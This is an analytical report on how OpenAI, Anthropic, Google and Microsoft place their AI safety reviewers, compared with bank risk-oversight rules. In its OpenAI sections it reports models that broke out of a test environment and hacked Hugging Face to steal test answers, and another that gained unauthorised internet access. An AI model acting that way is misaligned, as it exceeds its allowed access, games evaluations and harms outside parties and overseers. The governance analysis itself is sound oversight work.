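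In May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video at the trial of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an early funder of the company. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*, reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". According to AI Directory, a site that summarized her testimony, she checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and sent the model through the review anyway. The review took place because a senior executive doubted what the chief executive had told her, and a junior employee might not have checked.

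Musk's lawyer went further and claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, he asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume this was true, and the expert replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. If Murati was talking about the same model, her account contradicts the lawyer's. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle what Altman had told Murati.

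In these accounts, releases bypassed the safety board, or nearly did, without anyone removing a member or overruling the board's objections. An executive who can declare that a product needs no review can bypass the board at any time, even if a rule prohibits dismissing reviewers.

### Who recommends and who decides

In December 2023, a few weeks after the directors dismissed Altman and he returned, OpenAI adopted a policy for handling the most serious dangers of its models. The policy formed a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the approval process in much more detail and gives no part in it to the joint board with Microsoft.

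The 2025 framework covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. It sets two thresholds for each. A model with High capability would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

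Suppose a new model turns out to be very good at biology. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group can conclude that the model is below the High threshold, has reached it, or needs closer study, perhaps by outside experts in a laboratory. If it has reached the threshold, staff write a second report on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and blocking users who keep making them. The group then recommends a release, asks for more evidence or proposes stricter conditions. It is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

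The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Under the framework, leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". If the group kept asking for more tests, as in the standoff Leike feared, the chief executive could end the delay by deciding. The rule is sensible, because a committee could otherwise veto any product by never finishing its work, but it also means that the group has no power to block a release.

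The group also depends on the same executive because leadership appoints its members and its chair for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them and provides the resources for the safety work. The framework does not restrict early removal. Similarly, at Lehman Brothers, the executives who wanted larger deals could approve breaches of the limits on deals.

Some of the framework's provisions make an override harder to hide. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of test results and recommendations that omits highly sensitive information. When it is unclear whether a model needs a review, the group makes the final decision. Under this rule, the group would have answered the question Murati had to take to a lawyer, provided that executives brought it the case.

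The day before OpenAI published this version, it released its GPT-4.1 model without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced). It is not publicly known whether the advisory group made that judgment. Obsolete, an AI newsletter, also notes that OpenAI had earlier released a research tool weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, which described it as a frontier model.

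### The directors' committee

OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024. That September, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it and that Altman was no longer a member. Agreements with state attorneys general later gave the committee firmer powers over releases.

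Directors can stop a release only if they hear about a problem in time. The framework gives them access to information from leadership, but it doesn't give the advisory group the right to take a disagreement directly to the board. Natasha McCauley, a director until November 2023, testified at the Musk trial that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A later board with the same doubts would want to hear from the reviewers without going through the chief executive, as Meta's privacy committee can hear from its outside assessor.

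### Leaders who moved and teams that closed

OpenAI's safety groups changed leaders or structure at least six times in two years.

| Date | Group | Change | What its leader did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Preparedness | New head | Aleksander Mądry worked on AI reasoning |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Closed | Miles Brundage left OpenAI |
| Spring 2025 | Preparedness | Head stepped down; work spread over several teams | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela worked on healthcare AI |
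| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Closed | Joshua Achiam became chief futurist |
| July 2026 | Safety systems | Placed under a vice president of research and safety | Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Preparedness | Work split by subject; closure disputed | Dylan Scandinaro worked on self-improving AI |

All three heads of Preparedness stayed at OpenAI when they gave up the post. Mądry, a professor at MIT, moved without a public announcement. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had for a time been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His new subject, reasoning, was also important, because advances in it were about to drive much of OpenAI's progress. Candela announced his move himself, calling himself an "intern" who was returning to technical work after years as a manager. Nothing in his announcement suggests that anyone forced him out.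 Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from its rival Anthropic, went to study the effects of AI that improves itself, one of the framework's three risk categories.

Even if these moves each had a good reason, together they left little continuity. Candela led the team for about eight months and Scandinaro for about five, with most of a year between them. Lehman's risk department had a similar problem on a smaller scale when its new chief spent his first months learning the job.

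The Preparedness framework does not give the head of Preparedness a vote on releases, so OpenAI did not remove a veto by moving Mądry or Candela. The position mattered because of the evidence the team supplied. In 2024, staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, sources told Fortune (2024), and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI's practices were still "really rigorous" and disputed that such descriptions were fair. An advisory group can ask for more tests, but it may not know what a longer first round would have found.

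The changes in spring 2025 also moved some influence to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had consolidated all safety governance in the group under Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years and was in charge of decisions about which safeguards were necessary. This may have given one person a clearer role, though she could still only recommend. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The group's chair was supposed to rotate, so someone else may have held the position by then.

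### Two groups without a part in approvals

Brundage's AGI Readiness team studied how ready OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. Neither it nor the Mission Alignment team reviewed releases. When Brundage resigned in October 2024, he wrote that no leading developer, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and he cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. His staff joined other teams, and OpenAI's new chief economist took over the economic research.

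Rosie Campbell, who was on the team, testified at the Musk trial that OpenAI gave team members the chance to find other jobs in the company. She saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left. This is a common result of dissolving a team. OpenAI didn't have to dismiss Campbell and could accurately report that it had offered to keep her. Dissolving the team cost the company some of its capacity to study long-term dangers, but it didn't remove any approval that a product had previously needed.

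OpenAI set up its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company transferred all seven employees to other teams. OpenAI moved Achiam from an existing group into a new job as chief futurist, much as Lehman moved its chief risk officer, Antoncic, into a new policy post. But Antoncic had administered limits on trading, whereas Achiam is not known to have had any say over releases. Gizmodo reported that he resigned in July 2026, a few days before news of Heidecke's departure.

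Other parts of the company were also in turmoil. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August, including senior people in sales and applications. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests", and the company had closed its video app, Sora, while preparing to sell shares to the public. This supports the ordinary explanation for at least some of the changes. But a company that treats a risk team the same way as a video app may lose its overseers even if nobody wants less scrutiny.

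### A new reporting line in July 2026

Heidecke had led safety systems since 2024. His department trained models to behave safely and tested them for dangerous abilities. As he left, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her.

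The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* points out that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. The safety organization may therefore have lost less independence in July 2026 than the announcement suggested. Glaese had also led alignment work, so she was much better qualified than the former salesman whom Credit Suisse put in charge of Archegos's risks.

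The combined job still creates a conflict because Glaese shares responsibility for producing new models and for identifying reasons to delay them. Lehman's chief risk officer had reported to a manager with a similar conflict. An honest manager in that position may still find the case for going ahead more persuasive than an outsider would.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had covered the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, the head of safety.

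Much of the new structure is undisputed. Different senior people now handle different subjects, the work continues, and Scandinaro no longer leads it as a whole. Nobody appears to have lost a job. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the restructuring, so the company did not deny reorganizing the work.

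The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the result is still a team. The Financial Times reported that the subject leaders sit in different existing teams. OpenAI says they all answer to Jain, who could compare their findings and take a combined view to the advisory group. Both descriptions can be true, since people in separate departments can answer to the same person. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI issued its denial, and neither side published an organization chart.

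It was already unclear what OpenAI meant by a preparedness "team". In April 2025 it had told Obsolete that preparedness work was spread over several teams, yet in 2026 it hired a new head of Preparedness. It matters more whether anyone below Jain is responsible for dangers that cross subject boundaries. For example, a model might be only moderately good at biology but able to hack into a laboratory that holds the missing information. The biology leader and the hacking leader could each report an acceptable result, and Jain may have little time to notice the combination if she is also managing every other safety team.

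The timing made the report more damaging. OpenAI reorganized Preparedness soon after disclosing in July that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. But the sequence alone does not show that executives were reacting to the incident or trying to limit an investigation. The board's safety committee was overseeing the review of the hack, and OpenAI promised to publish a technical report.

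### The argument for integrating safety with research

Chen argued that the July reorganization would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Brockman said that more powerful technology needed "more robust" safeguards, and that the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

This argument is strongest for problems that arise during training. If a model starts looking for ways out of its test environment halfway through training, a safety researcher on the project can spot this within hours, change the training and try again. A separate reviewer who receives the finished model two weeks before its release can only ask for extra safeguards or a delay. By then, the company has spent the money and perhaps announced the date. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can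 become a place where people file warnings that no one acts on.

When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in 2024, several outside experts told The Information that keeping safety researchers separate might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could set them against everyone else. In the same article, The Information also warned that the new structure appeared to put more power directly under Altman.

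Critics of the 2026 changes objected that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Kokotajlo had complained in 2024, after leaving OpenAI, that people focused on AGI safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized", as Goldman reported. He was worried about their influence in the company, which does not necessarily grow when they move closer to the center of research.

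Distinguishing between making a model safer and deciding whether it is safe enough to release resolves much of the disagreement. Safety researchers usually do the first better when they work beside the people who build the model. The release decision is different because the builders want their work used and will tend to trust it. Banks recognize this when they let a risk officer veto a loan but not approve one. OpenAI could fully integrate its safety research and still keep a separate reviewer for releases. On paper, the Safety Advisory Group fills that role, but it relies on reports from the integrated teams and can only make recommendations.

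### The pauses of August and September 2026

Events soon gave some evidence of how the new structure worked. In August, OpenAI found that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it intended to release and held back its largest planned training run. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model the company had classified as Critical for hacking, and described stronger safeguards for its release.

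OpenAI paused work again on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

The pauses support Chen's argument. A company that treated safety as an obstacle to launches would not have interrupted training twice in two months, with competitors close behind and a share sale approaching. Chen had also promised safety staff more influence well before a model's release, and both pauses came at that early stage, when a reviewer at the end of the process could not have stopped the training runs.

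They are weaker evidence that integration was the cause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, reports that the company had already paused staff access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. That episode must have started before the changes to Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI also had strong outside reasons to be careful in August. The hack had drawn letters from members of Congress, and 42 state attorneys general were already investigating the company on other matters.

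The pauses also don't show that a reviewer could stop the company against its leaders' wishes. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not revealed who made the August decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Glaese presented the new rules at a press briefing, which suggests that research leaders supported them. If so, people with the power to act took the danger seriously, and that may be worth more than a formal veto. But independence matters when reviewers and executives disagree, and no disagreement over the pauses is public.

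### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Several outside experts argued in July that the models involved in the Hugging Face hack might already have reached the Critical threshold, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that OpenAI did not answer her questions about this and pointed to its continuing review.

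The threshold's wording left it unclear whether the hack qualified. It requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, or to carry out a new kind of attack from beginning to end when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson, whose group monitors AI companies, thought a plain reading covered the hack but conceded that the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough.

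A reviewer's reporting line is likely to matter most before OpenAI has called a model Critical, when someone has to interpret ambiguous evidence and the more cautious answer may stop the company's most valuable project. Once OpenAI has called a model Critical, its own published rule limits what it can do next, and breaking that rule would be embarrassing. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group gives its opinion on whether a model is Critical, and the executives who appointed the group can disagree. They could do so in good faith, as Lehman's executives did when they chose among several plausible calculations of the firm's risk limit.

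A dispute from earlier in 2026 followed the same pattern. Safety experts said OpenAI had released a coding model without protections that its framework required for models with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that those protections applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. The framework's text partly supports both readings.

### More points at which to stop a model

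By November OpenAI had added reviews earlier in a model's life. A model now needs one before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI has also started to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. While the September pause was in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that such documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also called fully rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star", because nobody yet knows how to make them as reliable for AI as for aircraft.

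These steps answer part of the objection to integration. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, so a reviewer can delay a model without proving that it is dangerous. An extra review before staff use matters because a model can do harm inside the company, or escape from it, without reaching a customer. That month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced outside assessors, who may notice if a review becomes a formality.

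How much blocking power the steps create depends on what happens when a safety case is incomplete on the planned date. If OpenAI holds the model back until the reviewer is satisfied, its overseers gain a blocking power that the Safety Advisory Group never had. If the chief executive can accept the remaining risk and continue, the reviewers gain only more chances to object. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which is the case by publishing how often its leaders decide against the advisory group's recommendation. In its framework, the company already promises to record those recommendations internally and to publish the reasons for each major release.

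## Microsoft, Google and Anthropic: how other AI developers place their safety reviewers

Microsoft closed a team that applied its AI principles to products. Google has moved groups of reviewers three times since January 2024, much as OpenAI has repeatedly moved its safety staff. Anthropic has kept a single post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and rewritten the rules around it. None of the three companies has a known rule against dismissing or reassigning these reviewers, so their cases are no better a test of the substitution argument than OpenAI's.

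### Microsoft closes a team and keeps an office

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (Mackie, 2023). The team helped product designers apply the company's AI rules, which a separate Office of Responsible AI wrote.

In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganization and moved most of the others to jobs elsewhere in the company. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, explained the change at a meeting afterward. He told the team that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He assured the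 staff that the team would continue, with more of its work done inside product teams, but Microsoft closed it in March 2023.

Executives seldom tell reviewers so plainly that their team is shrinking because the company is in a hurry. Even so, Montgomery may have believed that ethics specialists inside product teams would catch as many problems with less delay. The team closed during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people, an ordinary explanation for the loss of its last seven jobs. The layoffs explain the October cut less well, because Microsoft did not announce them until January.

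Microsoft called the team's work "trailblazing" and said its product teams now had people accountable for applying its AI principles (Meyer, 2023, *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*). It also said it was still investing in responsible AI, according to Neowin's *Microsoft lays off its team responsible for ensuring responsible AI*. But people in product teams answer to managers with products to launch, and the Office of Responsible AI had a different job from the team that closed. Former employees told Platformer that product staff often could not see how the office's principles applied to their work, and that the ethics team had existed to show them.

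The team could advise but apparently not block releases, so closing it removed a source of warnings and practical advice but no veto. In 2022 it warned that Microsoft's planned image generator could harm artists by imitating their styles, and suggested refusing requests that named a living artist. Employees said Microsoft began testing the product in some countries without adopting this suggestion, while the company said it had changed the product in response to the team's concerns. The safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI reviewed releases, but Microsoft bypassed it for the GPT-4 test in India soon after cutting the team to seven people.

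### Google's review team is split

Google's Responsible Innovation team checked internal projects against the company's AI principles, which at the time ruled out uses such as weapons. The team of about 30 people did more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard, according to Best of AI's *Google splits up its responsible AI team*. According to a Wired report carried by OODA Loop, the team was part of the compliance office in Google's global affairs division, so its managers were not the people building the products.

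In January 2024 the team lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, and Google split it up. About 10 percent of the staff stayed and the rest moved to the trust and safety department, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. That would have left about three people in the original team. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* notes that trust and safety was also part of global affairs, so the top of the reporting line stayed the same.

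A spokesperson said the change would strengthen the work by bringing it to the center of Google's trust and safety efforts. This is plausible because a large department has more staff than a team of 30. But it was unclear at the time who would handle the reviews, and Google had not told some of the employees, according to Sumability's *Google Restructures AI Ethics Team, Future Uncertain*. Product managers who don't know where to send a project for review may launch it without one.

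### Into Google DeepMind and out again

Three months later, in April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that a different group, the responsible AI teams in its research division, was joining Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It said it was also investing more in AI testing within trust and safety. For a while, then, some of Google's safety researchers worked in the same division as the people building the models, while most of its project reviewers worked in another.

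Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds can go on general release only after an internal governance body has judged the safety argument adequate. On paper, this body of company insiders can block a general release. The people who run the tests supply the evidence for its decision.

In August 2026 Google moved many of those testers. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that a Google DeepMind responsibility unit of roughly 90 people was going to global affairs, which runs the company's lobbying and public policy. The unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Staff told managers that the move would make them less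 independent and let them see less of what Google's Gemini teams were building. Some asked to go to research groups instead.

Google and OpenAI reorganized their safety testers in opposite directions within about a month, and critics said each move would make the testers less independent. Both objections can be right, because each new manager has a different conflict of interest. A research executive wants to release models. A head of public policy gains less from an early launch but has to persuade legislators that Google's models are safe, which is harder if a test shows that a model could help someone make a weapon.

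The loss of access may matter more than the new manager's motives. A tester who works in the laboratory can learn at lunch that a model has become much better at chemistry, while one in another division may hear about it only when somebody decides to send the model over, much as the Justice Department's inspector general had to wait for the FBI's files. If Google guarantees the unit access to models in training, the move could still leave it better placed than before, because it would have full information and a manager who does not build the product.

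A change of leadership may explain the timing. Demis Hassabis had stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman earlier that month, and several senior colleagues were leaving to start a company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework for the most severe risks of advanced AI, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The framework has included a Responsible Scaling Officer since its first version in September 2023. Under the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and handles reports of violations.

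Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists draft a report on the risks of its models, and colleagues criticize the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it. Read literally, this means that Anthropic's chief executive, unlike OpenAI's, cannot decide alone. The officer therefore comes closer to having a veto than any other AI reviewer described so far. But the policy provides no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two, so the strength of that veto is uncertain.

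The officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" for carrying out the policy. The policy sets no budget, minimum staff or share of compute, and it does not specify whether the officer can order more spending or only ask for it.

Staff who believe that Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously. They can choose among several recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect whoever made the report from retaliation, and update the board every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. These protections may not cover an officer who refuses to approve a model, because refusing is part of the job and does not necessarily involve reporting a breach.

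### Who could remove the officer?

The policy does not specify who appoints the Responsible Scaling Officer, who can remove them or who they report to. Anthropic does promise to maintain the position, and any change to the policy needs the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. An executive who wanted to abolish the position would therefore have to persuade the board, but the policy does not require board approval to replace the person who holds it.

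Both people known to have held the post also had another executive job. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, according to AI Productivity, a site that covers AI tools. Someone with both jobs has the same conflict of interest as OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, and may also have little time for the post.

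But Kaplan and McCandlish are also two of Anthropic's seven co-founders, which gives them a standing that no contract could give an ordinary employee. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a planned public share sale, a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A chief executive would find it awkward to push aside a fellow founder who shares in that control. This protection comes from being a co-founder, so it would disappear if Anthropic gave the post to a newly hired specialist.

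The trust offers a more indirect safeguard. It can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, so the trustees could eventually respond if executives got rid of an officer for being too cautious. They would first have to learn of the removal, and although the policy requires regular briefings for the trust on models and their risks, it does not require Anthropic to notify the trust when the officer changes.

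### What changed between versions

The officer's approval means more when a rule determines what happens if safeguards are missing. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) committed the company to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its safety procedures fell behind its ability to build more capable ones. Anthropic gave up much of that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The table compares the last version before the rewrite, from May 2025, with the one in force since July 2026.

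| Subject | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's purpose | Reducing catastrophic risk, mainly through the policy | Implementing the policy |
| Required safeguards not ready | Restrict release and further scaling | Judge whether benefits justify risks; a duty to delay applies only in certain competitive situations |
| When the board and trust learn of a decision to proceed | Before the company acts on it | Promptly after approval |
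| Who tells the board about serious breaches | The officer | The company |
| Who receives staff reports of breaches | The officer, with a route to the board if the officer is the subject | A choice of recipients |
| Staffing | About 5 to 10 percent of employees expected to work on security under one standard | No figure |

An officer who wanted to stop a model under the older version could point to a missing safeguard. Under the newer one, the officer may have to argue that the model's risks outweigh its benefits, a judgment that a chief executive can dispute in good faith.

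Anthropic says it made the change because it cannot control the total risk by itself. It argues that if it stopped while other developers continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it does not yet match. This is a serious argument, but under the changed policy the officer's power to insist on a delay depends partly on what other companies do.

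The rewrite did not weaken oversight in every respect. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its own risks with those that other developers create anyway. Staff also get more information than they once did. Anthropic used to give most of them only summaries of its safety reports, but since July 2026 it has promised the complete risk report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to all staff with regular clearance. The February rules had let all of those staff see the full report. Anthropic said some of the material had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

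### Reviewers who gained authority

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the clearest counterexample to the pattern of weakened reviewers. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, according to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), so executives can no longer pick a friendly reviewer without the trustees' agreement. Because this power comes from a change in written rules, it is easier to verify than Microsoft's and Google's assurances that their reorganizations would strengthen safety work.

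Google's reorganization of April 2024 may be another counterexample. Google moved its responsible AI researchers closer to model development and said it was spending more on testing. But it gave no figures for staff or money, and a little over two years later it moved the 90-person unit out of the laboratory.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic therefore paused even without its older commitment to do so. But Amodei supported this pause, so it does not show whether the Responsible Scaling Officer could hold back a model that the chief executive wanted to release.

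## Rules that protect a reviewer's powers and resources as well as the job

Regulators have written rules against some ways of sidelining an overseer without dismissal. The most detailed rules apply to banks, and many follow the guidelines of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The current guidelines build on principles from 2015. The committee cannot fine a bank, so its guidelines bind banks only where a national authority adopts them. Bahrain's central bank did so almost word for word in *HC-6.6.13* (2018), changing "should" to "must".

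### Reporting lines

Under the Basel guidelines, the board or its risk committee should approve "appointment, dismissal and other changes to" the position of chief risk officer. "Other changes" can include assigning the officer a new manager while leaving them in the job. The officer should also report directly to the board or its risk committee.

The OCC (2023), which supervises US national banks, has set "heightened standards" for those with at least $50 billion in assets. The board or its risk committee approves the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive, who must be one level below the chief executive. No executive of a front line unit, such as one that earns revenue, may oversee risk management.

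Neither MF Global nor Lehman Brothers was a national bank, but this wording would have ruled out both firms' reporting lines for their risk chiefs. MF Global's risk chief reported to a chief operating officer, and Lehman's reported to an investment executive.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies a similar idea to AI developers. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires them to assign responsibility for managing severe risks at every level of the company. One way to comply is to have an executive who monitors this work and does not run research or product development. OpenAI, which signed the code, could not give that role to its vice president of research and safety, but it could choose someone else or comply in another way.

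Most of these rules protect only the head of a department. One exception is a footnote in the Basel guidelines under which risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run. Credit Suisse did the opposite when it put a former salesman in charge of the team monitoring his old client.

### Closed teams

An EU bank cannot lawfully close its whole risk department. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024), which applies from January 2026, requires banks to have risk, compliance and internal audit functions with "sufficient authority, stature, resources and access to the management body" (the board). A bank needs prior approval from its supervisory directors to remove the head of any of these functions. The older version of the article, in a title called *Prudential Supervision*, required this approval only for the head of risk.

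But the directive does not list the teams that a department must contain. A bank could still disband the group that reviews hedge funds and spread its work among other risk staff. The European rulings on abolished posts don't protect such a group, because they concerned officials with legal tenure.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on public disclosure instead. Large AI developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their internal governance practices. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that names a review team in its framework and then closes it without publishing the change may break the law. It can avoid a violation by describing its governance vaguely,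 or by publishing an amended framework after the team has gone.

### Staff, money and compute

The Basel guidelines have the board approve the chief risk officer's budget and call for "sufficient staffing with the necessary experience and qualifications". Experience matters because a headcount would have missed much of what Credit Suisse's risk teams lost. The OCC makes the risk department responsible for maintaining the staffing it needs, which is difficult if somebody else controls the money. A 2018 EU regulation addressed that problem for banks that modelled their operational risk (losses from errors, fraud or system failures). Its chapter on *Qualitative Standards* kept business managers out of the budget decision by reserving it for the head of risk or a supervisory director.

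Article 38 of the GDPR requires an organization to give its data protection officer the "resources necessary to carry out" the officer's tasks. National privacy authorities enforce the article with fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Boards of companies that sign the EU's AI code must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people who manage severe risks. The inclusion of computing power is unusual. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission enforces.

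Like the GDPR, the code gives no amounts. An executive who grants a safety team a tenth of the compute it requested can call that appropriate, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team did give a percentage, but no schedule. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws on the code and SB 53 and has a section on resources. If a developer included such a section in its published SB 53 framework and committed to a specific amount of compute there, California could hold the company to it.

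### Information

The GDPR requires organizations to involve the data protection officer "properly and in a timely manner" in everything that concerns personal data. A company that sends its officer the plans the evening before a launch has probably broken this rule. A similar rule for accountants would have barred Cassano from keeping St. Denis out of the valuation at AIG.

Bank rules also protect the flow of information from the overseer to the board. Under the Basel guidelines, the chief risk officer should be able to meet the directors without executives present. The EU directive lets supervisory directors determine "the nature, the amount, the format, and the frequency" of the risk information they receive. They can ask for the largest breaches of risk limits to appear on the first page, for example, but they may not think to ask for information they don't know is missing.

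### Second routes to approval

The EU directive requires a bank's risk staff to be "actively involved" in all material decisions about managing risk. Lehman's risk managers had minimal input into its purchase of Archstone, which would have been hard to reconcile with this requirement. But involvement does not give the risk staff a veto, so executives can listen to them and go ahead anyway.

The OCC's standards at least make it harder to hide a disagreement, because the risk department has to tell the board about significant cases in which its assessment of a risk differs from the chief executive's. OpenAI's framework gives its Safety Advisory Group no comparable right. The 2019 settlement requires Meta to review every new product but leaves it free to automate the review.

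Executives can also keep the approval process but loosen its criteria, as Lehman did when it raised its risk limits. Under the EU code, AI developers decide in advance how much risk they will accept. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that this is meant to stop them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

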